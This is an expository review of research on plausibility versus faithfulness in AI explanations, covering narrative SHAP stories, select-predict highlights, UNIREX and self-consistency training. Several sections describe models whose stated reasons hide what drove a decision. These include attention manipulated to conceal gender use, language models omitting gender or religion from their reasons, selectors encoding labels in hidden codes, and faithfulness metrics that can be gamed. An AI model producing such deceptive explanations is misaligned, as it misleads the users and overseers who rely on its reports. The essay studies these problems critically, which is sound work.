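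In one survey, 66 members of the public each read two of these stories and answered yes or no to whether each was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction. They said yes 93.2% of the time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) instead reports that general users found the stories more convincing than SHAP and counterfactual explanations alone, in 93% and 90% of cases. (A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction.) But the 66 readers saw only a list of features and a story, with no SHAP values to compare it with. The abstract of the journal version of *Tell Me a Story!* reports that over 78% of the public found counterfactual stories about data in tables convincing.

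Martens and colleagues showed 82 people six photographs that a model had misclassified. Each person wrote a short story about what went wrong and then read one by GPT-4. In 75.4% of the responses, people found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own. One photograph showed a lighthouse that the model had labelled a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch. The blurring shows that the cloud affected the label, but the resemblance to a missile trail is only GPT-4's guess at the reason.

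Martens and colleagues also had GPT-4 write stories without telling it which part of the photograph had changed the label. People still rated 66.8% of these at least as convincing as their own, only 8.6 percentage points fewer than when GPT-4 was told. So GPT-4 could be fairly convincing about the model's mistakes without any evidence of what had caused them.

The stories based on SHAP also contain guesses. One, about a student who the model predicted would fail mathematics, suggests that poor health could be affecting the student's ability to focus. SHAP values can show that the health score moved the prediction, but not how health affects a student. Another story says that a rejected loan applicant lives in "their own house", although he rents, according to the data. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes checking claims about the SHAP values separately from general assumptions that a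 language model adds. Researchers can compare the claims with the original table, but the table can't confirm the assumptions.

The best evidence that stories help people understand comes from a fourth survey, in which 68 members of the public played bank employees. They answered four kinds of question about a credit-scoring model, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with SHAP plot |
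|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? (counted if it matched the model's) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The second matters most, because a reader who can predict the effect of a change has learned something about the model. The first may overstate how much the stories helped, because GPT-4 had to end each story with a summary and the question asked readers to choose a summary. Each question also used a different applicant, so some of the differences could come from the applicants.

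Martens and colleagues did not test whether plausibility produced these gains. The stories were in words, left out minor features and explained what the remaining ones meant, and any of this could have helped. A plain list saying "the main reasons were a negative account balance and unemployment" might have worked just as well. To find out, researchers would have to compare explanations that are equally clear but differ in how reasonable the model's grounds seem. The last row of the table suggests that an explanation can improve understanding without persuading, since the stories improved people's answers about the model but did not make them agree with it more often.

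The 36 data scientists in another survey also treated the stories as something for other people. Only 38.9% said a story made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% thought it would do so for a general audience. Five complained that the stories contained assumptions that might not be correct. Members of the public who saw only the story and a list of features had less chance of noticing these assumptions.

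### Trust in one answer and trust in the system

The argument from use and acceptance is that plausible explanations can make people more willing to use a model. Martens and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people are reluctant to use a model they don't understand, even when they know it improves decisions. An accurate system can't help patients if their doctors ignore it, so if plausible explanations persuade doctors to use it, that seems a point in favour of plausibility.

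Jin and colleagues reply by separating two kinds of trust. Local trust is trust in one answer, such as the AI's diagnosis for a particular patient. Global trust is trust in the system as a whole, which a doctor needs to keep using it. They accept that plausible explanations raise local trust. Thirty-five neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours with an AI's help gave its heatmaps an average plausibility score of 6.45 out of 10 when their final grade matched the AI's, and 3.82 when it did not. Prior agreement may have caused some of that gap, because a doctor who already agreed with the AI would be more inclined to find its heatmap plausible.

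Global trust is more than the sum of these moments. Jin and colleagues draw on theories of trust between people, in which trust grows through repeated experience, partly as people learn what to expect. Even an unreliable person can be predictable, which helps others decide when to depend on them. A confident, sensible explanation of a wrong answer makes the system less predictable, because users can no longer use its explanations to tell good answers from bad ones. Jin and colleagues argue that one such surprise can destroy trust that took a long time to build.

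The bee example shows how an implausible explanation could give someone a much better idea of when to rely on the system. Someone who learns that the model uses flowers to recognise bees will be less willing to accept "bee" for a fly on a daisy.

Jin and colleagues support the claim about global trust with theory, but they did not follow users over time to see whether trust collapses. It would also collapse only if users found out about the AI's mistakes. A doctor may learn from a later biopsy that the AI was wrong, but a bank that rejects an applicant never sees whether that person would have repaid the loan. Where mistakes stay hidden, plausible explanations could keep global trust high for years. Jin and colleagues consider this possibility and call it unethical because it leaves users open to manipulation. Greater acceptance also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Marusich and colleagues'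 experiment with 320 people, narrative explanations led people to follow the AI more often without making them more accurate.

### Which benefits need a convincing explanation

The benefits that people claim for plausibility need different things from an explanation.

| What the reader gains | What the explanation needs |
|---|---|
| Following what drove the answer | Familiar concepts, plain wording and a manageable length |
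| Predicting the model's behaviour on new cases | The same clarity, plus faithfulness |
| Noticing that the model relies on something odd | Clarity and faithfulness, even though the reasons will look implausible |
| Willingness to accept this answer | Reasons the reader finds convincing |
| Justifying the decision to a patient or an auditor | Reasons that people in the field accept, whether or not the model used them |
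| Learning about the subject | True reasons that the learner can connect with what they know |

The first three benefits require a clear explanation but not a convincing one, and they are equally useful whether the answer is right or wrong. They include most of what the nursing staff asked for, as well as the improved answers about the credit model.

The other three do depend on reasons that seem good to the reader, but they are benefits only if the answer is right. A nurse benefits from being able to write a sound justification for a correct dose. If the dose is wrong, a justification that reads just as well makes the mistake more likely to enter the patient's record and the next person less likely to question it. This danger is smaller in teaching, where someone has usually checked the answer beforehand. A doctor using an AI for a diagnosis usually doesn't know yet whether its answer is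 right, which is why they want an explanation.

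## Whether an explanation should try to convince

A doctor who doesn't yet know whether a diagnosis is right has no use for an explanation that would persuade them even if the diagnosis were wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg base an ethical argument on this point in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, where they also argue that faithfulness alone is not enough.

### What the reader wants and what the explainer wants

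Jacovi and Goldberg treat plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. People explain things to learn, to teach, to check what someone else has understood, to assign blame, or to justify and persuade. Someone who asks why an AI system made a decision wants to understand how the system reached it, and can then judge whether the steps were sensible. If the system's explanations aim to persuade, their goal differs from that person's.

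The conflict matters most when the decision is wrong. An explanation that reports the real cause of an error shows the reader an honest mistake, but one that substitutes a more plausible reason is more like a lie, which people generally consider worse. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

A classifier has no intention of deceiving anyone, but the people who choose what to reward in training and testing can produce deceptive explanations without meaning to. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) makes this point about companies that choose explanations by testing users' reactions. A company that keeps whichever explanation draws the fewest complaints will tend to keep one that hides ethical problems, even if nobody there wants to hide them.

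Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already distinguished descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which are made less faithful to suit the reader. This definition of persuasion is very broad. It would include cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can read it, which few people would call dishonest. Jacovi and Goldberg object more narrowly to reasons included to win agreement. Herman suggests producing the descriptive version first and then adapting it for readers, which would let researchers see how much faithfulness is lost in the adaptation.

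### "Iran" and "disappointed"

Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a select-predict model, which has two parts. A selector processes the whole text and passes a few words to a predictor, which chooses the label using only those words. These words serve as the highlight explanation.

In an invented example, a model wrongly labels this film review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model treats "Iran" as a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", partly because favourable reviews contain phrases like "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive, so "Iran" drove the decision. But people avoid giving a country as a reason for disliking a film, and the selector has learned to imitate the reasons people mark. It therefore chooses the label "negative" because of "Iran" but selects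 "disappointed" as the reason.

The following invented figures show how the predictor can conform to this even though "disappointed" is the weaker sign.

| Reviews containing "disappointed" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Also mention Iran | 90 | 10 |
| Do not mention Iran | 30 | 70 |

Of these 200 reviews, 120 are negative, so the word "disappointed" alone points to the right label only 60% of the time. Now suppose the selector passes it on only when the review also mentions Iran, and passes on other words the rest of the time. Then

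$$P(\text{negative} \mid \text{review contains "disappointed"}) = \frac{120}{200} = 0.6$$

$$P(\text{negative} \mid \text{selector passes on "disappointed"}) = \frac{90}{100} = 0.9$$

The predictor can now rely on "disappointed" as much as it could on "Iran", because the selector has already used "Iran" to determine when to send "disappointed".

Another selector might openly pass on "Iran" from the same 100 reviews. The predictor gets 90 labels right with either selector, so training that rewards only correct labels rewards both equally. If training also rewards agreement with human rationales, the selector that passes on "disappointed" scores higher, because annotators marked that word in the negative reviews and never marked "Iran". Using human rationales therefore changes the explanation, but the model still relies on "Iran".

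To the user, the error then looks like an innocent overreaction to one word. A developer might try to fix it by adding more reviews that say "not disappointed", but the model could still mark down films about Iran.

The example is hypothetical, so we can't infer from it how often training on human rationales has this effect. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately produced a similar effect. Their model read short biographies and labelled each person a physician or a surgeon, using data in which most of the surgeons were men. They penalised it during training for putting attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". The share of attention on those words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. With the gender words removed from the biographies, accuracy was only 93.3%, so the penalised model was almost certainly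 still using them. It could do so because this kind of network mixes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention.

Three graduate students then looked at biographies highlighted according to the attention weights. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original highlights, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). The experiment had only three readers, and the penalty targeted particular words instead of rewarding human-like reasons. Still, it shows that penalizing a model for how its explanation looks can change the explanation without changing what the decision is based on.

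Language models also give plausible-sounding reasons for decisions that depended on something else. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills but never gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. A sentence about the applicant's religion shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. Neither study shows that training for plausibility caused these omissions.

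### Answers hidden in a highlight

Requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't solve this, because researchers have generally accepted a select-predict highlight as faithful if the highlighted words were provably the only ones the predictor saw. "Disappointed" meets that standard. A highlight can even meet it while carrying the answer in a code, which Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation.

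*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple code. The selector works out the label from the whole text, then passes on the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor only has to count the words. For the review from Cannes, which begins "Shown at Cannes", the explanation of a positive label would be "Shown".

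Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found a code of this kind in a trained model (*Have We Learned to Explain?*, 2021). The selector read images of handwritten digits and could pass only one pixel from each to the predictor, which still identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel reveals very little about a digit's shape, but the selector can use the pixel's position to signal any of the ten answers.

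A code can develop from accidental patterns in the training data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, had a selector pick about 10% of each beer review without regard to the label, and trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the first predictor had learned accidental patterns in its training fragments. This failure would normally be harmless, but when the selector and predictor train together, the selector does better by sending more of whatever the predictor already responds to, which can turn an accidental pattern into a code. In an example that Liu and colleagues call cherry-picked, the selector's whole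 explanation for a positive label is a full stop.

Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether existing select-predict models allow such codes. They had a separate classifier predict the model's decision using only the positions the selector had marked, without any of the words. For one well-known method, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news stories with four possible topics, where chance is 25%. On another dataset, which had three labels, it did no better than chance.

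They caution that these results do not prove that the predictor uses the pattern, only that nothing guarantees that it doesn't. The link could have an innocent cause. If reviewers tend to leave their complaints until the end, for example, highlights that simply mark the complaints will cluster there too. As late as 2024, *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* reported that no known method of this type could rule out hidden information in its selections.

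Requiring explanations to be plausible would rule out absurd reasons such as a full stop or a single pixel, but it would not stop a selector from passing on its decision in code. Zheng and colleagues describe a disguised code in which the selector again chooses the label first, but then passes on the three most positive or most negative words in the text. The highlight looks sensible, but it doesn't show the reader how the selector chose the label.

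### Matching what readers take a highlight to mean

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, these failures come from a mismatch between what a highlight is and what readers take it to be. Because people tend to see intentions in a model's behaviour, they read a highlight as if someone had marked the words for a purpose. They may take it for a summary of the important words, made before reaching a decision, or for evidence supporting a decision already made. A select-predict model guarantees neither. The selector may already have determined an answer, so its choice of words may not be a neutral summary, and when the words are selected, the predictor has not yet made the decision they supposedly support.

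Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for "aligned faithfulness". The explanation must describe the decision process accurately, and readers must understand it as describing that process.

Their own design makes highlights work as evidence. The predictor reads the whole text and chooses a label. The selector then looks for words that support this label, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same label when it sees only those words. If $m$ is the predictor, $x$ the full text and $h$ the highlighted words, the check is

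$$m(h) = m(x)$$

The highlight now means "these words are enough for the model to give this label". The selector cannot determine the label through its choice of words, because the predictor has already chosen it.

This check rules out the codes, but it would still allow the highlight in the Iran example. Suppose the predictor labels the whole review negative because of "Iran", but would also give that label if its only input were "disappointed". Then "disappointed" passes the check. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this limit and do not claim that the highlight contains all the evidence. The highlight is accurate for a reader who understands it as *some* of the evidence, but a reader who takes it for the whole reason won't learn that "Iran" affected the label.

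They add a step that could help, in which the reader picks the label they expected and marks the words they think support it. A program then looks for the smallest addition that brings the model back to its actual decision. In one example, a model labelled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. It would have chosen correctly without the headline, and adding any one of three words from the headline brought back the mistake. For the film review, someone could mark "interesting" as a reason for a positive label, and the search might find that adding "Iran" makes it negative. That would expose the real reason, provided the program reports every word that has this effect and not just the one that seems most reasonable.

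Zheng and colleagues object to choosing highlights after the decision. They argue that a model that sees only a few words is reading a kind of text it did not train on, so its answer may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg's design partly meets this objection, since they also train the predictor on randomly highlighted texts. Zheng and colleagues would prefer highlights that come before the decision, from a selector whose workings people can understand, but their own experiment shows that such a selector is a long way off. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten of a model's selections, then tried to tell which highlights belonged to the original versions of other sentences and which to slightly reworded versions. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing.

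### Whether this is plausibility under another name

Aligned faithfulness resembles plausibility because it makes readers' expectations part of the standard, but it also requires accuracy and a different kind of fit with the reader. Rizzo and colleagues warn that relying on the intentions people see in a model can make explanations more plausible regardless of whether they are faithful. The accuracy requirement guards against this.

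Readers have expectations about how an explanation works, for instance that the marked words are the ones the model used. They also have beliefs about the right answer and what would be a good reason for it. An accurate highlight on "Cannes" fits the expectations but not the beliefs. The highlight on "disappointed" gives readers a reason they find acceptable, but fails their expectations because the word did not drive the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to fit those expectations and readers to decide for themselves whether the reasons are good.

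Researchers can study these expectations without asking whether readers agree with the model. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) describes experiments in which people looked at highlighted text and rated how important each word had been to the model. Word length, sentence length and the number of examples people had already seen affected their ratings, even though the highlighting showed each word's importance explicitly. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the highlighting of neighbouring words also affects these ratings. The 2022 paper presents corrections for word length and repeated exposure. Such corrections bring readers' understanding closer to what the highlighting shows without making the model's reasons more agreeable.

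The distinction is harder to keep when readers expect a model to reason as they do. Jacovi and Goldberg's examples of Trojan explanations include highlights whose link to the label would seem arbitrary to the user, such as commas for one label and full stops for the other. But if negative reviews in the training data contained more commas and the model learned to rely on them, highlighting the commas would accurately report how a strange model works, which is what a developer needs to see. The designer could correct readers' expectations by telling them that the model counts commas, or could highlight more sensible-looking words instead, which is the pursuit of plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg reject. They say little about this choice because they assume that designers control the model's decision process but not how readers interpret it.

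Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, allow that designers can sometimes shape how people see a system. They also propose a different test, under which an explanation succeeds if it gives the reader a picture of the system that further observations do not contradict. Someone who believes that "disappointed" decided the label will expect the review to stay negative when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", but the label changes, so the picture is wrong. The test does not depend on whether the reader finds the model's reasons convincing, so it is a good way to separate alignment from plausibility.

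It depends on somebody trying the right change. Jacovi and colleagues accept this and leave it to society or regulators to decide how thoroughly people should search. They also describe faithfulness as useful but not necessary for a successful explanation, since people accept one another's explanations without a guarantee that they are correct. Their standard is weaker than aligned faithfulness, because the "disappointed" highlight would count as a success until someone thought of swapping the country.

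### Readers who want a justification

Jacovi and Goldberg assert that people who ask for AI explanations do not want to be persuaded, but give no evidence about what users want. Some people do want an argument for the AI's answer. Miller's survey of the social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (first released in 2017), defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone made it. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) points out that people in high-stakes jobs often have to justify their decisions whether or not they use AI, and argues that AI explanations should help them do so.

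The demand for convincing explanations is old. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts that many early expert systems, which reasoned with rules that people had written, explained themselves by listing the rules they had applied. This proved inadequate, so developers began adding arguments for the decisions, and researchers argued that these helped the systems win acceptance. The review also warns that explanations that rely too much on justification can become persuasion.

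A lawyer's brief is openly meant to persuade, and nobody thinks it dishonest for that reason, because the judge knows that the lawyer is arguing for a client and that the other side will reply. The lawyer also doesn't claim to be describing how they came to hold any opinion. Similarly, a mathematics teacher gives the clearest proof of a theorem rather than explaining how someone discovered it, and the pupil can check each step.

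So trying to convince is not deceptive in itself, but it becomes deceptive when the reader takes an argument for the answer as a report of how the system reached it. One AI expert whom Meske and colleagues interviewed observed that generative AI can add something correct that played no part in the original classification. Such an addition could be good in a justification, but it would be false in an account of what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is strong against convincing explanations that claim to report how a decision was made, but it doesn't apply to every convincing text that an AI system might write.

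The conflict of aims remains even if the explanation is called a justification. A patient who asks for the case for a treatment wants it to convince them if the treatment is right, but not if it is wrong. Training that rewards text only for being convincing favours a persuasive case whether or not the treatment is right. Courts limit this problem by hearing the other side, and pupils can check a proof, but a patient reading an AI system's advice at home may have neither protection.

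In law, people often need both an explanation and a justification of a decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes an explanation as giving the main factors behind a decision, and a justification as adding why the decision is right and just. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's religion, and the applicant also has large debts. The bank could write a respectable justification that mentions only the debts. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that justification cannot replace explanation when an AI system exercises power over people, because it does not show what procedures and evidence produced the decision. It adds that explanations may be needed most when a decision is unjustified. The applicant needs to know that the refusal was based on religion to challenge it, and a convincing argument about debt makes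 that harder to discover.

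## Training explanations to be faithful and plausible together

If plausible explanations help readers but can also give them a false picture of the model, an obvious compromise is to require explanations to be both plausible and faithful. Training on human rationales is not enough by itself because, as the "Iran" example shows, it can change the displayed reason without changing the decision. UNIREX, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, adds an explicit penalty for unfaithfulness. It is the fullest early proposal to train for both properties, though it used much smaller language models than today's.

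### How UNIREX works

UNIREX has a task model, which reads the whole text and labels it, and an extractor, which gives every word an importance score. The highest-scoring words become the highlight. Training reduces a sum of three losses, which are numbers that measure how badly the system is doing:

$$\text{total loss} = T + w_F F + w_P P$$

where $T$ is the task loss, $F$ the faithfulness loss and $P$ the plausibility loss.

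The task loss is high when the model predicts the wrong labels. The faithfulness loss is high when the highlights score poorly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the plausibility loss is high when the extractor's scores differ from the words people marked. The weights $w_F$ and $w_P$ set how much the faithfulness and plausibility losses count.

The task and faithfulness losses update the task model, while the plausibility loss updates the extractor. The faithfulness loss can't update the extractor because choosing the top words is an all-or-nothing step that provides no gradient. UNIREX therefore adjusts the model to behave as the highlight describes, rather than adjusting the highlight to describe the model.

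Suppose the extractor has learned from people to mark "acting" and "superb", but the task model relies on "Cannes". The faithfulness loss penalises the model for staying confident when the two marked words are removed, and for losing confidence when it sees only those words. The model can reduce both penalties by starting to use the marked words. If it does, the highlight becomes accurate because the model has improved, and even Jin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate use of human reasons.

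In the separate design, the task model and the extractor are two complete language models. In the shared design, they share an encoder, the large network that turns text into numbers, and each adds only a small output layer. All three losses then update the encoder. Chan and colleagues expected the separate design to give the extractor more capacity to imitate people, and the shared design to give it more information about how the task model decides.

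Both designs have a problem when the model predicts the wrong label. Annotators mark words that support the correct label, so the extractor learns to give reasons for a label the model did not choose. Chan and colleagues think this is acceptable because the model is also learning to predict the correct label. That is reasonable for most texts, but not for the ones the model continues to get wrong.

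### What the combined score adds together

Chan and colleagues tested UNIREX on five datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST), full-length film reviews (Movies), commonsense questions (CoS-E), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and sentence pairs where the model judges whether one follows from the other (e-SNLI). They compared methods on a combined score, the plain average of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. The faithfulness score averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the plausibility score averages two measures of agreement with human rationales. They scaled each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1.

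The shared design averaged 0.820 across the datasets, 32.9% higher than the strongest competitor, A2R+P, which averaged 0.617. A2R+P is a select-predict model that Chan and colleagues had also trained on human rationales.

| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Task | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, shared design | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| UNIREX, separate design | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
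| Separate design without the faithfulness loss | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Gradient-based highlights, without the plausibility loss | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| A2R+P | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The 32.9% gain came from better performance on the task. A2R+P was just as plausible and scored higher on faithfulness, but it predicted labels much less accurately. Its lead on faithfulness is partly an artefact, because its predictor sees only the selected words and so automatically gets a perfect sufficiency score. On comprehensiveness, the shared design beat A2R+P on all five datasets.

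A high combined score doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Without the faithfulness loss, the separate design had the lowest faithfulness of any method trained on human rationales, yet its combined score was 21% higher than A2R+P's. It also scored higher than the version of UNIREX trained for faithfulness but not plausibility.

Adding the faithfulness loss to the separate design gives better evidence for joint training, at least on the measures used. The system's faithfulness score roughly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.50, while the plausibility of its highlights stayed the same. On SST, comprehensiveness rose from 0.142 to 0.319 and accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 93.8%.

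It is less clear whether plausibility training reduces faithfulness. On SST and e-SNLI, both UNIREX designs scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency than the gradient-based version without plausibility training. On MultiRC they did much worse, with the shared design scoring 0.198 on comprehensiveness compared with 0.505 for the gradient-based version. These versions produce highlights in different ways, so plausibility training may not be the cause.

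Chan and colleagues also asked five people to judge highlights for 50 sentences from SST. The annotators rated how well each highlight fitted the model's label, giving the separate design 3.96 out of 5 and human rationales 4.00, but their ratings agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.16). They also guessed the model's label from the sentence and the highlight, and were right 83.6% of the time with the separate design. Without highlights, their guesses matched the correct label 92.0% of the time. Since the model was right about 94% of the time, the highlights don't seem to have helped people predict its label.

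The same study showed that overlap with human rationales can poorly predict what people find convincing. A2R+P's highlights matched the human ones closely, but people guessed its label correctly only 41.2% of the time and rated its highlights 2.97 out of 5. For example, it labelled the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" as positive, but its highlight supported the correct label, negative, and was like the one people had marked for that label. All five annotators gave the highlight the lowest rating.

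### A weighted sum or a minimum condition

When training minimizes a sum of losses, greater plausibility can make up for lower faithfulness. Suppose two explainers accompany equally accurate models, so their task losses are equal, and a designer gives the faithfulness and plausibility losses a weight of 0.5 each.

| Explainer | Faithfulness loss | Plausibility loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
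| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 |

The designer would choose B, which is much less faithful but even more strongly ahead on plausibility. A designer who instead required the faithfulness loss to be no more than 0.3 would choose A, because B fails the requirement however plausible it is. In symbols, the designer would

$$\text{minimise } T + w_P P \quad \text{subject to } F \le 0.3$$

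Changing the weights in the sum changes how much plausibility it takes to compensate for unfaithfulness, but some amount usually will. A beats B if faithfulness gets more than 1.75 times the weight of plausibility. With weights of 1 and 0.5, for example, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65. But a third explainer with a faithfulness loss of 0.5 and a plausibility loss of 0.1 would then score 0.55 and beat A, even though its faithfulness loss is far over the limit.

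Whether it is acceptable to give up some faithfulness for plausibility depends on what the explanation is for. A developer skimming hundreds of film reviews for odd patterns might tolerate some inaccurate highlights if the rest are easy to read. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan gains nothing from a false reason that sounds sensible. For that person, an explanation should have to be faithful before its plausibility counts at all.

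A minimum condition on faithfulness requires somebody to pick a limit, even though a loss of 0.29 differs little from one of 0.31. If the designer then picks the most plausible explainer that passes, it will often only just pass. Individual explanations can also be far worse than an average loss of 0.25, so in high-stakes uses it would make more sense to test each explanation and withhold the ones that fail. Readers would sometimes get no explanation, but that is still better than a false one.

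UNIREX could include such a rule, but Chan and colleagues did not use one. They tried weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and kept whichever gave the best combined score on held-out data. They say researchers can weight the parts of the combined score differently when some matter more than others.

### Whether the two properties conflict in practice

No one would have to choose between A and B if some explainer had a faithfulness loss of 0.2 and a plausibility loss of 0.1. Studies disagree about how often explanations can be both faithful and plausible, and much of the disagreement seems to come from what they compare. The two properties tend to rise together across different models, but among methods for explaining the same model, the more plausible ones are often less faithful.

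In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compared how faithfully six versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model explained their own answers. They measured faithfulness by activation patching. They ran each model on a question, then on a version with a few words changed so that the answer should be different. They then copied one internal state from the original run into the altered run and recorded how far this restored the original answer. They repeated this for every word position and layer to map which states mattered for the answer. They made a similar map for the explanation and scored faithfulness by how similar the two maps were.

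GPT-4o rated the plausibility of the explanations on six criteria, such as clarity and sufficient detail. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on both datasets that Yeo and colleagues examined, though they urge caution because the sample was small. Another reason for caution is that one of the six criteria was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o had no way of checking.

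The correlation may also reflect general ability. On a test of recognising statements that defy common sense, the smallest Gemma model without instruction tuning had a faithfulness score of −0.06 and an accuracy of 52%, while the largest with instruction tuning had 0.51 and 95%. A more capable model may write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful, without either property causing the other.

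Other comparisons of models fit this pattern. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful on every measure they considered. On medical questions, *LExT* (2025) found that Llama and Gemma did fairly well on both faithfulness and plausibility, while Phi 3.5 and the medical model Meditron did poorly on both. These results can help someone choose a model, but they don't show that the more convincing of two explanations for the same model's answer is likely to be the more faithful one.

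The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility is easier to find when researchers keep the model the same and change how they explain it. *CAuSE* (2025) explains classifiers that take more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Its explanations were more faithful than an alternative method's, but further from reference explanations.

Sun found a similar trade-off in CLUE, a method that explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain. CLUE points to agreements and conflicts between a claim and the evidence. One version steers the model's attention towards the relevant phrases, and another only mentions them in the prompt. The steered version was more faithful, but people rated the prompted version as more helpful. Sun suggests this was because the phrases were fragmentary and left out context that people consider important.

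Still, CLUE's explanations were more faithful than those from an ordinary prompt, and people generally preferred them. So both properties can improve when the starting point is poor. An explainer with losses of 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.8 for plausibility could move towards either A or B without getting worse on either measure. The conflict starts when no such improvements are left. After further experiments on step-by-step reasoning, Sun concludes that plausibility and the current measures of faithfulness "need not improve together".

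### Training for self-consistency

Researchers can also train a model to give more faithful explanations and then check whether the explanations have become less plausible. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, did this with two small Llama models that answered multiple-choice questions. They first estimated how much each word of the question had influenced the answer. They then had the model write five explanations and estimated each word's influence on each explanation. They called an explanation self-consistent if the words ranked in much the same order by their influence on it as by their influence on the answer.

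For every question, the researchers paired the most self-consistent explanation with the least self-consistent one and trained the model to favour the first, a form of preference training. In one typical comparison, the average rank correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206, where 1 would mean identical rankings, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training on only the most self-consistent explanations made self-consistency worse.

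Three annotators then rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, which averaged 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The training did not noticeably reduce plausibility, but this was a weak test because self-consistency had improved only a little and scores so close to the maximum leave little room to see differences between explanations. Admoni and colleagues describe the ratings as a sanity check.

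Self-consistency also does not guarantee faithfulness. Both this measure and activation patching compare what influenced the answer with what influenced the explanation, but neither checks the explanation's content. The word "Iran" could strongly influence a model both when it labels a review and when it writes the explanation, perhaps because it is generating a different reason to give instead. The two patterns of influence would match, but the explanation could still mention only "disappointed".

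### If the faithfulness measure is wrong

The main objection to joint training is that researchers can't optimise faithfulness directly, so they optimise a proxy, such as a deletion test. If unfaithful explanations can pass the test, a system trained for both faithfulness and plausibility may learn to produce unfaithful explanations that pass it and convince people.

One of Chan and colleagues' own experiments shows how flexible the proxy can be. They trained task models on SST to be faithful to several fixed sets of highlights, including human rationales and their inverse, which favours the words people had *not* marked. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 with the human rationales and 0.242 with the inverse, while a standard gradient-based method on an ordinary model scored 0.119. Accuracy was between 93% and 94% in all three. The model trained on the inverse may depend on the unmarked words, or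 it may have learned to become less confident whenever certain words are missing. Comprehensiveness alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Sufficiency was much worse with the inverse highlights (0.357 against 0.249), so requiring good results on both tests gives some protection.

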